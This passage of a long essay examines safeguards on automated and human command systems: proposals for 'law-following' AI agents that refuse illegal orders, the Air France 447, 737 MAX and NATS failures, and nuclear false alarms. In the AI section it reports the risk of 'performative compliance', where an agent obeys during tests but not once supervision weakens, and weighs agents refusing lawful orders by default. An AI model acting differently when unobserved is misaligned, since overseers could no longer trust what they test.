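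A small group is a better check if each member is indispensable, as under the two-person rule for nuclear weapons, if the leader cannot appoint or dismiss them all, and if they can talk to each other. But indispensable people can also block lawful orders. If each of the ten is absent, mistaken or obstructive 2% of the time, about 18% of lawful operations will fail. That failure rate may be tolerable for sending troops into a parliament, which should almost never happen, but not for sending police to a shooting.

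### AI agents that refuse illegal orders

O'Keefe and colleagues propose building the power to refuse into *AI agents*, by which they mean systems that can do computer-based tasks as competently as human experts. A "law-following" agent would be loyal to the person it works for only within the law, and would refuse to take illegal actions on that person's behalf. They call an agent without that limit an "AI henchman".

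One model for a machine that can refuse unlawful orders is the human official. American soldiers have a duty to disobey some unlawful orders, and civil servants have a right to refuse them, though its extent is unclear. Officials who break the law can also be prosecuted or sued. A machine doesn't fear either, so its designers would have to give it another reason to obey the law.

O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a prison warden who wants to punish a prisoner for disrespect. He forges a doctor's note that stops the prisoner's medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue the warden, and the state will probably pay. If an AI agent running the prison forged the note, there might be nobody to sue, because the agent is not a legal person, the staff were deceived and the state may be immune. O'Keefe and colleagues propose keeping AI agents out of such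 jobs unless someone has demonstrated that the agents rigorously follow the law. They would consider enforcing this through hardware, for instance with chips that run only certified agents. They are sceptical of banning government AI agents altogether, because the agents could improve public services and might be necessary for supervising other AI.

It is unclear whether anyone can reliably build such an agent. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that developers do not yet know how to make AI systems dependably obey any set of constraints. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) warns of "performative compliance", in which an agent obeys the law during tests but stops when supervision weakens.

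Even if an agent works as intended, ten thousand copies of the same model are likely to give the same answer to an order. That would be excellent if the answer were right, but a wrong answer would be a common-mode failure. Soldiers differ in what they know, fear and believe, so some may refuse when others obey. A president who meets a refusal from the model could also order technicians to install a different one, and the safeguard would then depend on whether the technicians refused.

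### Who decides what is illegal

An AI agent has to decide whether an order is illegal before it can refuse on that ground. O'Keefe and colleagues see problems with letting the agent rely on its own reading of the law, because it could reach an eccentric conclusion and act on it everywhere. They find it more appealing for the agent to predict how a court would rule, provided the prediction does not depend on bribing the judge or hiding evidence. But many rules that bind a government never come before a court. In the United States, the president can also issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch, and it is unsettled whether an agent could lawfully ignore one.

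The Korean case raised both easy and hard questions. To decide that night whether the declaration was lawful, an agent would have had to judge whether there was a real emergency. The Constitutional Court ruled on the declaration's lawfulness 122 days later, after first deciding that it could review such a political decision. Its 8–0 ruling ran to 114 pages, according to I-CONnect's *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon*. After nearly two years, the Supreme Court was still divided over whether Han's proposal of a cabinet meeting was criminal.

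The order to drag members out of the Assembly was much easier to judge. The constitution allows special measures under martial law that affect the government and the courts, but it does not list the legislature with them, and it gives the legislature the power to end martial law. A soldier or a machine could have refused that order without deciding whether the declaration was valid. A short list of prohibitions for armed systems, such as never using force to prevent a legislature from voting, looks more practical than a general duty to obey the law.

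Somebody would still have to write the list and settle disputes about it. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that a single judge could change the behaviour of every law-following agent at once, and suggest that a panel of judges drawn at random from around the country hear such disputes first. That would make it harder for a president to pick the judge. But the Assembly voted about two and a half hours after Yoon's declaration, and a panel would have to rule at least that fast or the agents would need a default to follow in the meantime. If they refused orders by default, a false claim of illegality could leave a government unable to defend itself during a real attack. If they obeyed, a leader could have an illegal order carried out before the judges met.

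## Aviation: taking over from automation

An airline pilot whose autopilot disconnects may have less than a minute to take control, whereas the officers in Seoul who wanted to slow down an order had an hour or more. Airlines train crews for this, and investigators reconstruct the failures almost second by second, so the evidence about takeovers is much better in aviation than in jails or policing. The crew of an Air France jet did not understand what their aircraft was doing. An Ethiopian crew knew the prescribed override but could not complete it. British air traffic engineers had a backup that stopped for the same reason as the main system.

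### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Its recorders lay on the seabed for almost two years. The sequence of events below comes from the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency.

The aircraft measured its speed with pitot probes, small tubes that face into the airflow. Ice crystals probably blocked them in a storm at 35,000 feet. The measured speeds no longer agreed, so the autopilot disconnected. The flight-control computers also switched from "normal law", which prevents a pilot from stalling the aircraft, to "alternate law", which did not provide that protection on this occasion. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose much of their lift. The pilot has to lower the nose to recover.

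The captain had left for his rest break eight minutes earlier, and the less experienced of the two co-pilots was flying.

| Minutes and seconds after the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | The co-pilot takes the controls and soon pulls the nose up |
| 0:11 | His colleague says "we've lost the speeds" |
| 0:31 | The left-hand speed display is correct again |
| 0:46 | The stall warning begins to sound continuously, for 54 seconds |
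| 1:37 | The captain returns |
| About 2:12 | The co-pilot lowers the nose, and the stall warning starts again |
| 4:23 | The aircraft hits the sea |

The original fault was brief, with the left-hand airspeed display wrong for 29 seconds, the standby instrument for 54 and the right-hand display for 61 at most. The standard fallback for lost airspeed is to set a known nose angle and a known engine thrust, which together give a safe speed. The nose had been about 2.5 degrees up before the disconnection. If the pilots had kept it near there and restored the thrust that the automatic system had just reduced, they would have had correct airspeed readings again in about a minute.

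Instead the nose rose to 11 degrees within ten seconds. The aircraft lost speed as it climbed to about 38,000 feet, and it stalled. It then fell at 10,000 feet a minute or more with its nose still up.

### Why the crew did not recognise the stall

The co-pilot formally took over within a second or two, saying "I have the controls", but neither he nor his colleague ever worked out that the aircraft was stalling.

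The computers had detected that the speeds disagreed, but they did not alert the crew to this. The screen listed consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust and the change of control law. It also showed a maximum speed but no minimum, which may have led the crew to think the danger was flying too fast. As in the takeovers Bainbridge described, the pilots had to act on minimal information, but they also had a great deal of irrelevant information to read.

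The stall warning was easy to disbelieve. It had sounded twice, briefly, just after the autopilot disconnected. Nearly all the crews who heard such warnings in earlier incidents had thought them irrelevant. A different alert had been sounding for 34 of the 46 seconds before the long stall warning began. The aircraft was shaking, which on an A330 happens only near a stall, but pilots had also learned to associate shaking with excessive speed. Guidance bars on the main display kept disappearing and coming back, and at times they indicated that the pilot should raise the nose.

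The warning also stopped when the stall was at its worst. If the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers treated the readings of the wing's angle as invalid and silenced the alarm. When the co-pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the alarm came back. On at least two occasions he responded by pulling up and the alarm stopped, so the wrong action appeared to him to solve the problem.

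The captain did not recognise the stall either. He had missed the first 97 seconds, and his colleagues could tell him only that they had lost control and tried everything. The aircraft was still close to its cruising height, so he could learn little from the altimeter. A supervisor called to a jail's control room in the middle of a failure would have the same difficulty working out what had happened.

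The co-pilots' training had not prepared them for this. They had practised stalls in a simulator, but only at low altitude and when they expected them. Neither had trained in a real aircraft to fly by hand at high altitude, where the margin before a stall is much smaller. Both had done a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed within the previous six months, but it produced no warning messages, while the real failure produced many.

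The BEA concluded that the industry's safety model was also at fault. The industry had assumed that a crew would steady the aircraft, diagnose the failure and then find the right procedure. A crew that fails to steady the aircraft has no time to diagnose anything, so all the later safeguards fail too, which the investigators called a "common failure mode".

Earlier incidents had given some warning before the crash of Air France Flight 447. In the cases the BEA studied, crews who lost their airspeed readings in cruise generally did not carry out the emergency manoeuvre. Airbus, Air France and the regulators concentrated on the probes, which Air France replaced on its first aircraft two days before the crash. They assumed that having a procedure was protection and did not notice that crews were not using it.

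### Pilot error or corporate manslaughter?

On 21 May 2026 a Paris appeals court convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter over the 2009 crash. According to AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026), the court called them "solely and entirely responsible". A lower court had acquitted them in 2023, finding that they had made mistakes but that nobody could prove the mistakes caused the crash. The presiding judge said the lower court had ignored the chain of causes in which the pilots acted. AP's *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing* (2026) reports that each company received the maximum fine of €225,000 and that both said they would appeal.

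The ruling goes further than the BEA's investigators, who do not assign blame. They listed the pilots' inputs among the causes, along with training, cockpit design and poor use of earlier incidents. The BEA's account fits the evidence better. Other crews also ignored brief stall warnings, so blaming these pilots alone would be wrong. But those crews stayed close to their flight paths, so these pilots' control inputs clearly mattered.

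### The Boeing 737 MAX

The engines of the 737 MAX are larger and sit further forward than those of earlier 737s, which tends to push the nose up when the wing is already at a steep angle. To counteract this, Boeing added software called MCAS, which lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS acted only when the autopilot was off, the flaps were up and a sensor on the side of the fuselage showed a steep angle.

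The aircraft had two such sensors, but the original MCAS relied on one at a time. If that one gave a false reading, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly. This happened on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, so the Lion Air crew did not know it existed. After their crash, Boeing issued instructions for handling a false activation, which Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* describes. Pilots should first counter the stabiliser's movement with the electric trim switches. If necessary, they should then disconnect the electric motor and turn a wheel in the cockpit by hand. Ethiopian investigators concluded that the crew of flight 302 knew about these instructions.

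### A wheel too heavy to turn

After two MCAS activations, the Ethiopian crew used the cut-out switches. The switches stopped MCAS but left the pilots with only the hand-operated wheel, according to Aviation Week's *ET302 Interim Report Fingers MAX Flight-Control System, Offers No Analysis*. The pilots had not fully reversed the nose-down movement before using the switches, so they had to pull hard on their control columns to keep the nose up.

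Pulling on the column deflects the elevators, the hinged surfaces behind the stabiliser. The air then presses on the tail in a way that resists the screw the pilots are trying to turn. For a given position of the controls, this load grows roughly with the square of the airspeed. The engines had stayed at take-off thrust, and the aircraft exceeded its maximum operating speed of 340 knots. Compared with flight at 250 knots, the load at 340 is

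(340/250)² ≈ 1.85

times as great. The crew therefore had to turn the wheel when it was much harder to turn, and every second of delay let the speed build up further.

FlightGlobal reports that the Ethiopian inquiry called the manual forces "unbearable". The captain said "Put them up", apparently an instruction to reconnect the motor. Reconnecting it also reconnected MCAS, which pushed the nose down for a fourth time and sent the aircraft into its final dive.

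The cut-out switches worked, but they disconnected the motor the pilots needed to undo what MCAS had already done. On the previous generation of 737s, one of the two switches disconnected only the automatic commands and let pilots keep using electric trim, but on the MAX either switch disconnected both. A stop button that cut power to a jail's doors would have the same flaw.

Investigators disagree about whether the crew could have avoided the heavy wheel. In comments reported by AIN (2022), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) argued that the force on the control columns would have stayed manageable, even with the motor disconnected, if the crew had followed the procedure. It wanted the inquiry to examine why they had not used more electric trim and whether they understood how speed affected the wheel. The Ethiopian bureau left these comments out of its final report, so the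 NTSB (2022) published them itself, and the NTSB (2023) later added further criticisms. France's BEA (2023) accepted the findings on MCAS but asked for more analysis of the crew's performance before MCAS activated.

The criticism shows that the override depended on doing the steps in the right order and early enough, but not that the wheel was usable by the time the crew tried it. The night before the first crash, a Lion Air crew had stopped MCAS with the same switches and landed safely. The override could therefore work, but it left little room for a slow or incomplete response.

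### Four seconds or ten

Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct an unwanted stabiliser movement. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in a September 2019 report that Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator by activating MCAS without the other alerts that a faulty sensor sets off. These include a shaking control column and warnings that the two pilots' speed and altitude displays disagree. The pilots in the tests therefore had an easier problem to diagnose than the pilots in the accidents.

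A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that official guidance assumed pilots would respond within four seconds, but that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten in a simulator in 2012. MCAS could move the stabiliser by about 0.27 degrees a second, up to 2.5 degrees at a time. At that rate, it would have moved the stabiliser about 1.1 degrees in four seconds and reached the limit within ten. One test pilot's reaction is weak evidence of a typical time, but it should have prompted Boeing to test the assumption on ordinary crews with all the alerts sounding.

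### One flight plan stops two systems

NATS, which runs most of Britain's air traffic control, lost its automatic processing of flight plans on 28 August 2023, a busy public holiday. The UK's Civil Aviation Authority commissioned an independent panel to investigate, and the panel's report, *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), traces the failure to one correctly completed plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris.

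The software had to find where the flight would enter and leave British airspace. It found the entry point, then searched for an exit point that was also in the airline's original plan. It rejected two candidates that were not in the plan, then tried Deauville in France, which has the code DVL. The plan did contain that code, but it referred to Devil's Lake in North Dakota. As a result, the data showed the aircraft leaving British airspace before entering it.

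The main system shut itself down to avoid sending corrupt data to controllers. The backup took over, processed the same flight plan with the same software, and shut down too. This all happened within about 20 seconds. The two systems had separate rooms, power supplies and data feeds, which protected them from a fire or a broken cable but not from an error in the software they shared.

Restarting them did not help. The system that delivered the plans had received no confirmation of this one, so it kept the plan at the front of the queue. Each time engineers restored the connection, the delivery system resent the plan and the software stopped again.

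NATS had asked the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, to allow for duplicate codes. The programmers missed part of the logic, and neither company's tests caught the omission. The software then handled more than 15 million flight plans before this combination occurred.

The panel thought the system should have set the bad plan aside and carried on. NATS replied that the software could not determine whether one plan was faulty or many, so stopping was safest. A limit on rejected plans could have addressed much of that concern. The software could have set aside one plan and alerted an engineer, then stopped if several more failed soon afterwards.

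### Sixty flight plans an hour

At busy times the automatic system processed about 800 plans an hour. Staff at seven terminals could enter about 60, or 7.5% of the normal load, which is one plan every seven minutes at each terminal. Automatic processing was down for 5 hours and 55 minutes. If plans had kept arriving at the usual rate, the backlog would have reached

(800 − 60) × 5.92 ≈ 4,380 plans.

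Staff would have needed another 73 hours to enter them by hand, even if no new ones arrived.

NATS prevented such a backlog by restricting flights. It allowed 360 an hour from 11 a.m., then 60 from about 12:30 and 30 from 1 p.m. The control system also held four hours of already processed flight plans, although these became less accurate as aircraft changed speed or route. Staff therefore spent most of their effort updating the plans of flights already in the air.

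Nobody reported a safety incident as a direct result of the failure. Air traffic control has something close to a safe state, because most aircraft can wait on the ground. It still affected more than 700,000 passengers and others, and probably cost between £75 million and £100 million.

NATS estimated that providing 80% of the automatic capacity by hand during the seven busiest months would require about 200 more staff and cost £10.75 million a year. One failure on this scale would cost as much as seven to nine years of the extra staffing. But the extra staff would prevent only part of the loss, and NATS expected them to make more errors. The panel accepted that a full manual backup was not worth the cost and asked NATS to look for smaller improvements.

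### Four hours to reach the manufacturer

NATS could have saved more by calling the right people sooner. It had four levels of technical support:

| Level | Who they were | When they became involved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | General engineers, always on site | 8:32 a.m., when the system stopped |
| 2 | Specialists, on call at home that day | 9:06 by phone; on site at 11:47 |
| 3 | Design experts, not on the rota | 11:53 |
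| 4 | The manufacturer | 12:39 p.m. |

The manufacturer's engineers isolated the bad flight plan soon after joining, and automatic processing resumed at 2:27 p.m. The level 2 engineer had tried remote fixes, but only someone on site could do a full restart, and the journey took an hour and a half. The system's design also made it hard to verify the engineer's password. No single manager was in charge of the incident, and the documentation on how the systems connected was poor.

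The problem was the escalation rules, which the engineers had followed. If NATS had given each level 30 minutes before calling the next, the manufacturer would have joined at 10:02. If the rest of the repair had still taken an hour and 48 minutes, automatic processing would have returned at 11:50, more than two and a half hours earlier than it did. This estimate is somewhat optimistic, because the manufacturer said the engineers' earlier work had helped it rule out several causes.

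NATS estimated that keeping a level 2 engineer on site at all times would require 102 more staff and cost at least £11.5 million a year. The panel instead recommended better cover at the busiest times. A time limit on each level would cost much less and would also help when the specialist is on site but cannot solve the problem.

Airlines and airports complained that NATS was slow to tell them about the failure. NATS first contacted Eurocontrol, which manages traffic flow across Europe, more than two hours after the failure, and some regional airports learned of it from the BBC. NATS worried that early warnings might cause needless disruption, but the panel sided with the airlines, which could have used the extra time to prepare.

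### Backups that fail differently

A dissimilar backup does the same job in a different way, so that one fault is less likely to stop both systems. NATS already used different software in the main and backup versions of its most safety-critical systems, such as radar and radio. It had not done this for flight plans because of the cost, and neither NATS nor the manufacturer knew of another provider that had. The panel recommended that NATS review where it needs dissimilar backups.

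Separately written versions of a program are not fully independent. In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of one program from the same specification. Over a million tests, different versions failed on the same inputs much more often than expected by chance, because programmers found the same parts difficult. A second program might still have prevented the NATS failure, because the specification there was correct. It would help less if the specification itself were wrong.

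Dissimilar backups also help only if they differ in the part that fails. The A330 has two types of flight-control computer, with different hardware and software, but that could not help Air France 447 when all its pitot probes iced up. Airbus has offered a backup display that estimates speed from the wing's angle to the air, without using the pitot probes. However, A330 crews are not supposed to use it above 25,000 feet, so it would not have helped Flight 447 at 35,000 feet.

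The repaired MCAS compares both angle sensors and switches itself off if they disagree by more than 5.5 degrees. With only two sensors, it cannot determine which is wrong, but pilots can fly the aircraft without MCAS. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required this change in November 2020. It also limited MCAS to one activation per steep-angle event and restricted its force so that pilots can always overcome it with the control column. If an override is still slow or takes too much effort, it may be better to limit the automated action that the override must counter.

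### How much skill pilots keep

Bainbridge predicted that operators would lose skills they did not use. Stephen Casner and colleagues tested this in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). They put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and varied how much automation the pilots could use on routine and non-routine flights. They graded the pilots' performance and asked what they were thinking about.

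The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising a failed instrument. Those whose minds wandered more when the automation was on tended to do worse on these tasks. The study was small, and pilots who know they are in an experiment are probably more alert than they would be on a routine overnight flight. The result still fits Air France 447, where the crew's most damaging failure was that they did not recognise what was happening.

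A larger study found that manual flying skills can fade too. For *Flying the Needles* (2016), Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann had 126 airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make fewer landings, flew less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance better than total experience did.

The co-pilot flying Air France 447 had logged 368 hours in the previous six months, with 18 take-offs and 16 landings. Even if he had performed all of them himself, and assuming, for illustration, five minutes of manual flying each time, he would have flown by hand for less than three hours, which is under 1% of his time in the air, and never at cruising altitude.

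### Practice, surprise and reporting

Since 2013, the FAA has encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand on ordinary flights when conditions allow. Its 2022 guidance on managing the flight path repeats the advice. Since 2019, U.S. airlines have also had to use simulators to train pilots in full stalls and other upsets. The BEA had recommended regular stall exercises, including at high altitude.

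Pilots who only repeat the same exercise can become good at it without being ready for surprises. Annemarie Landman and colleagues (2018) trained two groups of ten pilots to handle control problems. One group practised them in a predictable order, while the other faced them unexpectedly and in varied forms. The second group took longer to identify failures during training but did better in a later surprise test. The study had only 20 pilots, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. A jail could still copy the method cheaply by not announcing which door or panel will fail in a drill.

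Aviation also collects reports of failures that did no harm. In the United States, pilots can report their mistakes confidentially to NASA rather than to the regulator that licenses them. Reports can omit important facts, however. The Lion Air crew who survived MCAS reported faulty speed and altitude readings, but not the shaking control column or their use of the cut-out switches. Indonesian investigators listed the omission as a contributing factor in the next day's crash.

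### What does not transfer to jails and police

Airlines can rely on pilots to take over from automation partly because pilots are selected, licensed, trained on a particular type of aircraft and tested repeatedly in simulators. Most officers at a jail's control panel have no comparable preparation. A jail could require each officer to open a wing by hand twice a year, but that would still be much less training than pilots get.

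Staffing differs even more. An airliner normally has two pilots, who have only one aircraft to fly if the autopilot fails. An officer at a panel may have dozens of doors to control, and Cometa's control room had more than 4,500 tags to monitor. Skill does not solve that problem, so NATS's rate of 60 plans an hour is a better comparison for a jail than a pilot's reaction time.

Aviation's failure rates are also misleading where someone is trying to cause the failure, as at the New Orleans jail and the Gaza fence. The icing happened by chance while the captain was out of the cockpit, and the Los Angeles flight plan disrupted British airspace by accident.

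Lessons are also harder to share when an adversary could exploit them. Investigators can publish exactly how ice crystals caused a failure on an aircraft because publication does not make another such failure more likely. If a jail published a list of the doors that do not lock, prisoners could use it. The jail could instead report the fault in confidence to the manufacturer and to other jails with the same locks, and publish the details after the repair.

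## Nuclear command: human checks and backup control

When a computer fails, air traffic controllers can keep aircraft on the ground until engineers repair it. Nuclear commanders have no equally simple way to stay safe, because an enemy might attack while the system is down. The United States and the Soviet Union therefore built checks to prevent a mistaken launch and backup systems for ordering a launch after an attack. False alarms have tested the checks several times, but the backups have never been tested in a nuclear war.

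### Always and never

A nuclear weapon must always work when the lawful authority orders its use and never work otherwise, which the political scientist Peter Feaver called the "always/never" dilemma. A cell door poses a similar problem, but a failure with nuclear weapons could destroy a city. Weapons that might not work could also invite the attack they are supposed to deter.

Measures that help with "always" often make "never" harder. The Nation's *Eric Schlosser and the Illusion of Nuclear Weapons Safety*, a review of Schlosser's history of nuclear accidents, gives two examples. Leaders in deep bunkers are more likely to survive but find it harder to control their forces. Weapons on alert are more likely to escape destruction but are also closer to being used if a warning turns out to be false. For much of the Cold War, American bombers stood armed on the runway, ready to take off within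 15 minutes.

A coded lock has the opposite effect. It stops a thief or a rogue officer from using a weapon, but also a loyal crew that never receives the code. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer, wrote in 2004 that US commanders had for years left the locks on Minuteman missiles at a setting the crews already knew, so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force later denied this. If Blair was right, commanders had disabled a safeguard against unauthorized use to make sure that crews could carry out an authorized launch.

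### Two people, a code and a lock

The two-person rule requires at least two authorised people to be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon or its launch controls, and each must be able to recognise if the other does something wrong. In a Minuteman control centre, two officers must act together to launch. The rule protects against one person who is disturbed, corrupt or careless, but not against a false message that both people believe.

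Crews use codes to confirm that an order came from someone entitled to give it, but a genuine order may still be a terrible one. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training as a missile officer, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the training and discharged him. Officers may refuse unlawful orders, as some did in Seoul, but a missile crew has little information for judging whether a launch order is lawful. The two-person rule also doesn't apply to the US president, who can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's consent.

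Use-control locks, which Americans call permissive action links, keep a weapon from arming until someone enters a code that the weapon's custodians do not normally hold. They are fail-secure, so a weapon stays unusable without its code.

The United States also separates warning from launch. In 1979 and 1980, the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US–Canadian organisation, assessed whether an attack was under way, while the Strategic Air Command (SAC) controlled the bombers and land-based missiles that would respond. By contrast, the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 both identified the target and fired at it. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) recommended keeping the two jobs apart because each involves different considerations at a time of great pressure. Everyone they asked agreed,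 but they found that hardly anyone had formally studied the question.

### Test data on live screens, November 1979

On 9 November 1979, a simulated Soviet attack from a software test appeared on NORAD's live warning displays. The simulation showed more than 200 missiles launched from submarines. It also appeared on displays at SAC and the Pentagon, and senior officers joined an emergency conference call to assess it.

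Harold Brown, the defence secretary, described the response to the false alarm in a report to President Carter, who received it with Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that the warning did not fit their other information. The radars and the satellites that detect the heat of a launch were working normally and showed nothing. This evidence was independent of the faulty display because it reached the command posts directly from the sensors.

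The conference judged the attack false less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, counting from when the test data appeared. Either time would have been fast enough for a missile from Soviet territory, which takes about 30 minutes to arrive, but perhaps not for one from a submarine near the coast.

The officers involved could launch fighters and command aircraft, but they could not order a nuclear strike. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, without him aboard. Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, writes that US bombers and missiles went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear forces. Although Brown had a motive to reassure the president, his report is probably the better source on this point because it was secret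 and he wrote it within two weeks of the event.

Engineers could not reproduce exactly how the test data had got onto the live displays, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). The remedy was a separate test centre that cost $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO. Moving the tests off the live system was a good repair because it worked without a full explanation of the fault.

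### A faulty chip, June 1980

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In 1980, a chip costing less than 50 cents began replacing some of the zeros with twos.

In *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, reconstructs the events of 3 June 1980. The times in the original records differ by a minute or so in places.

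| Washington time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:25 a.m. | SAC's display shows two missiles from submarines, then 200 |
| 2:27 | SAC's duty controller sends bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 2:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected a launch |
| 2:29 | The crews are apparently told to stop the engines but stay on board |
| 2:31 | SAC's display shows 2,020 missiles from Soviet territory |
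| 2:37 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 missiles from submarines |
| 2:39 | The Pentagon's duty officer calls a conference |
| 2:49 | He raises it to the level that brings in senior commanders |
| 2:51 | Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 2:57 | The conference ends, and SAC ends its alert a minute later |

The officers had three reasons to disbelieve the displays. The direct feeds from the sensors were blank, the numbers fit no pattern that an attack would produce, and the command posts saw different numbers. At one point, the Pentagon's display showed 220 missiles that had supposedly landed. According to Hart and Goldwater, all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong.

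The incident still lasted 32 minutes, slightly longer than a missile takes to fly from the Soviet Union. Hart and Goldwater say the duty officer called the higher-level conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this explanation too generous, since NORAD had already said the information was false. The conference also triggered new precautions, including the Pacific aircraft's take-off. The officers' checklists had steps for responding to an attack but none for handling a display they did not trust.

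SAC's duty controller had the authority to start the bombers' engines, and the SAC commander could take further steps to protect the aircraft. Sending them to attack would have required many more steps and the approval of senior leaders. Starting the engines was a reasonable precaution because the crews could turn them off again. This precaution was harder to justify on 6 June. Engineers were running the same equipment to reproduce the fault when the false missile warnings reappeared, and SAC sent its crews out again. A software change meant to catch the error had failed. SAC kept its alert going for 13 minutes after the Pentagon's conference ended.

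NORAD's own displays had stayed clear on both days because their data came by another route. This was good evidence that the warnings were false, but NORAD's staff could not see what they were sending to everyone else. NORAD added a screen showing its staff the outgoing messages and changed the line checks so that they no longer resembled attack warnings. SAC told its duty officers that they should normally compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data before sending out the crews. In the meantime, NORAD switched to a backup computer with completely different hardware and software, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). In that memo to Carter, Brown also worried that repeated false alarms could lead someone to ignore a real one.

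The warning may have come closer to reaching the president than official accounts suggest. The National Security Archive quotes former CIA director Robert Gates, who recalls hearing about it from Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser. An aide, William Odom, woke Brzezinski at 3 a.m. to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to say there were 2,200. One minute before Brzezinski planned to phone Carter, Odom called a third time to say other warning systems showed no launches. Carter would have had three to seven minutes to order retaliation.

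The Archive dated this episode to November 1979, and Kimball dated it to 3 June 1980. The June date fits the reported hour better, because that alarm began just before 2:30 a.m. The story is second-hand, but if it is accurate, Brzezinski was preparing to recommend retaliation while officers at the command posts already doubted the warning. That failure would resemble the one at Kenwood High School, where word that the gun alert had been cancelled did not reach the people acting on it.

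### What Stanislav Petrov could decide

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a Soviet early-warning bunker south of Moscow. Tensions were high, with the United States about to deploy new missiles in Europe (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000, *False alarm, nuclear danger*). The computer reported the launch of one American missile, then four more. Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for the flames of rocket engines.

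NTI's *The Man Who Saved the World* says that Petrov's decision may have saved the world from all-out nuclear war. His job was to assess satellite warnings and report them. He had no means of launching missiles, although some popular versions of the story have him refusing to do so. The computer sent its alarm up the chain of command automatically, so he could not have kept it from his superiors. At least three higher command centres would have assessed it, and only the country's top leaders could have ordered a strike, which Petrov could not have stopped.

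They also probably would not have ordered one based on a warning from his satellites. Soviet planners expected to absorb an attack and then retaliate with the weapons that survived. A warning could have led the General Staff to issue a preliminary command that prepared the forces, but the plan was to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before launching. Blair, however, thought that leaders who had been told missiles were on the way, and had only minutes to decide, would have retaliated. The plan is good evidence of what the leaders intended, but they had never had to follow it with missiles apparently in the air.

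Petrov had much weaker evidence than the American officers. In 1979 and 1980, they could compare their displays with the sensors, which showed no missiles. The same check would not have helped Petrov, because his alarm came from the sensors themselves. Soviet ground radars had detected nothing, but this was little evidence against an attack because they could not yet have seen a missile launched minutes earlier from the United States. He relied mainly on his training, which had taught him that a real attack would involve hundreds of missiles. That was a sensible guess about how the Americans would behave, but it would not have exposed the American false alarms, in which the displays showed hundreds or thousands of missiles.

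His report still mattered. The system's designers were proud that it used computers instead of people to judge whether a launch was real, and he had to tell his superiors that the computer was wrong. If he had confirmed the alarm, they would have had more reason to believe it and less time to find the mistake.

### Fifty missiles out of contact

Besides launching on a false alarm, commanders risk being unable to launch when they should. This second danger arose on 23 October 2010, when officers at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost normal contact with 50 Minuteman III missiles, one-ninth of the US land-based missile force.

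Five underground control centres, each normally responsible for ten missiles, shared a network with all 50. The centres took turns checking the missiles' condition. One centre began transmitting at the wrong time and jammed the network. Air & Space Forces Magazine compares the effect to 50 people talking at once on the same walkie-talkie frequency. Officers took about 45 minutes to find and isolate the problem. They transferred control of all 50 missiles to a single centre, then brought three of the other four back.

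The cause was a replacement circuit card that sat an eighth of an inch out of its slot, according to KSL's *Margin for error 1/8 of an inch in nuclear world* (2013). The same thing had happened in 1998, and the Air Force never carried out some of the recommendations investigators made then. One was to lay a straight edge across the cards after replacing any of them, to check that they were level.

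Officials said the missiles could not have launched by accident. *No Significant Threat From Missile Communication Glitch, Officials Say* (Cronk, 2010) reports that an airborne control centre could have taken over from the underground crews for a deliberate launch. The Air Force did not activate this backup because the country was not on high alert, according to *Pentagon cites hardware glitch in ICBM outage* (Los Angeles Times, 2010). The incident therefore showed that a backup was available, but did not test whether it would have worked.

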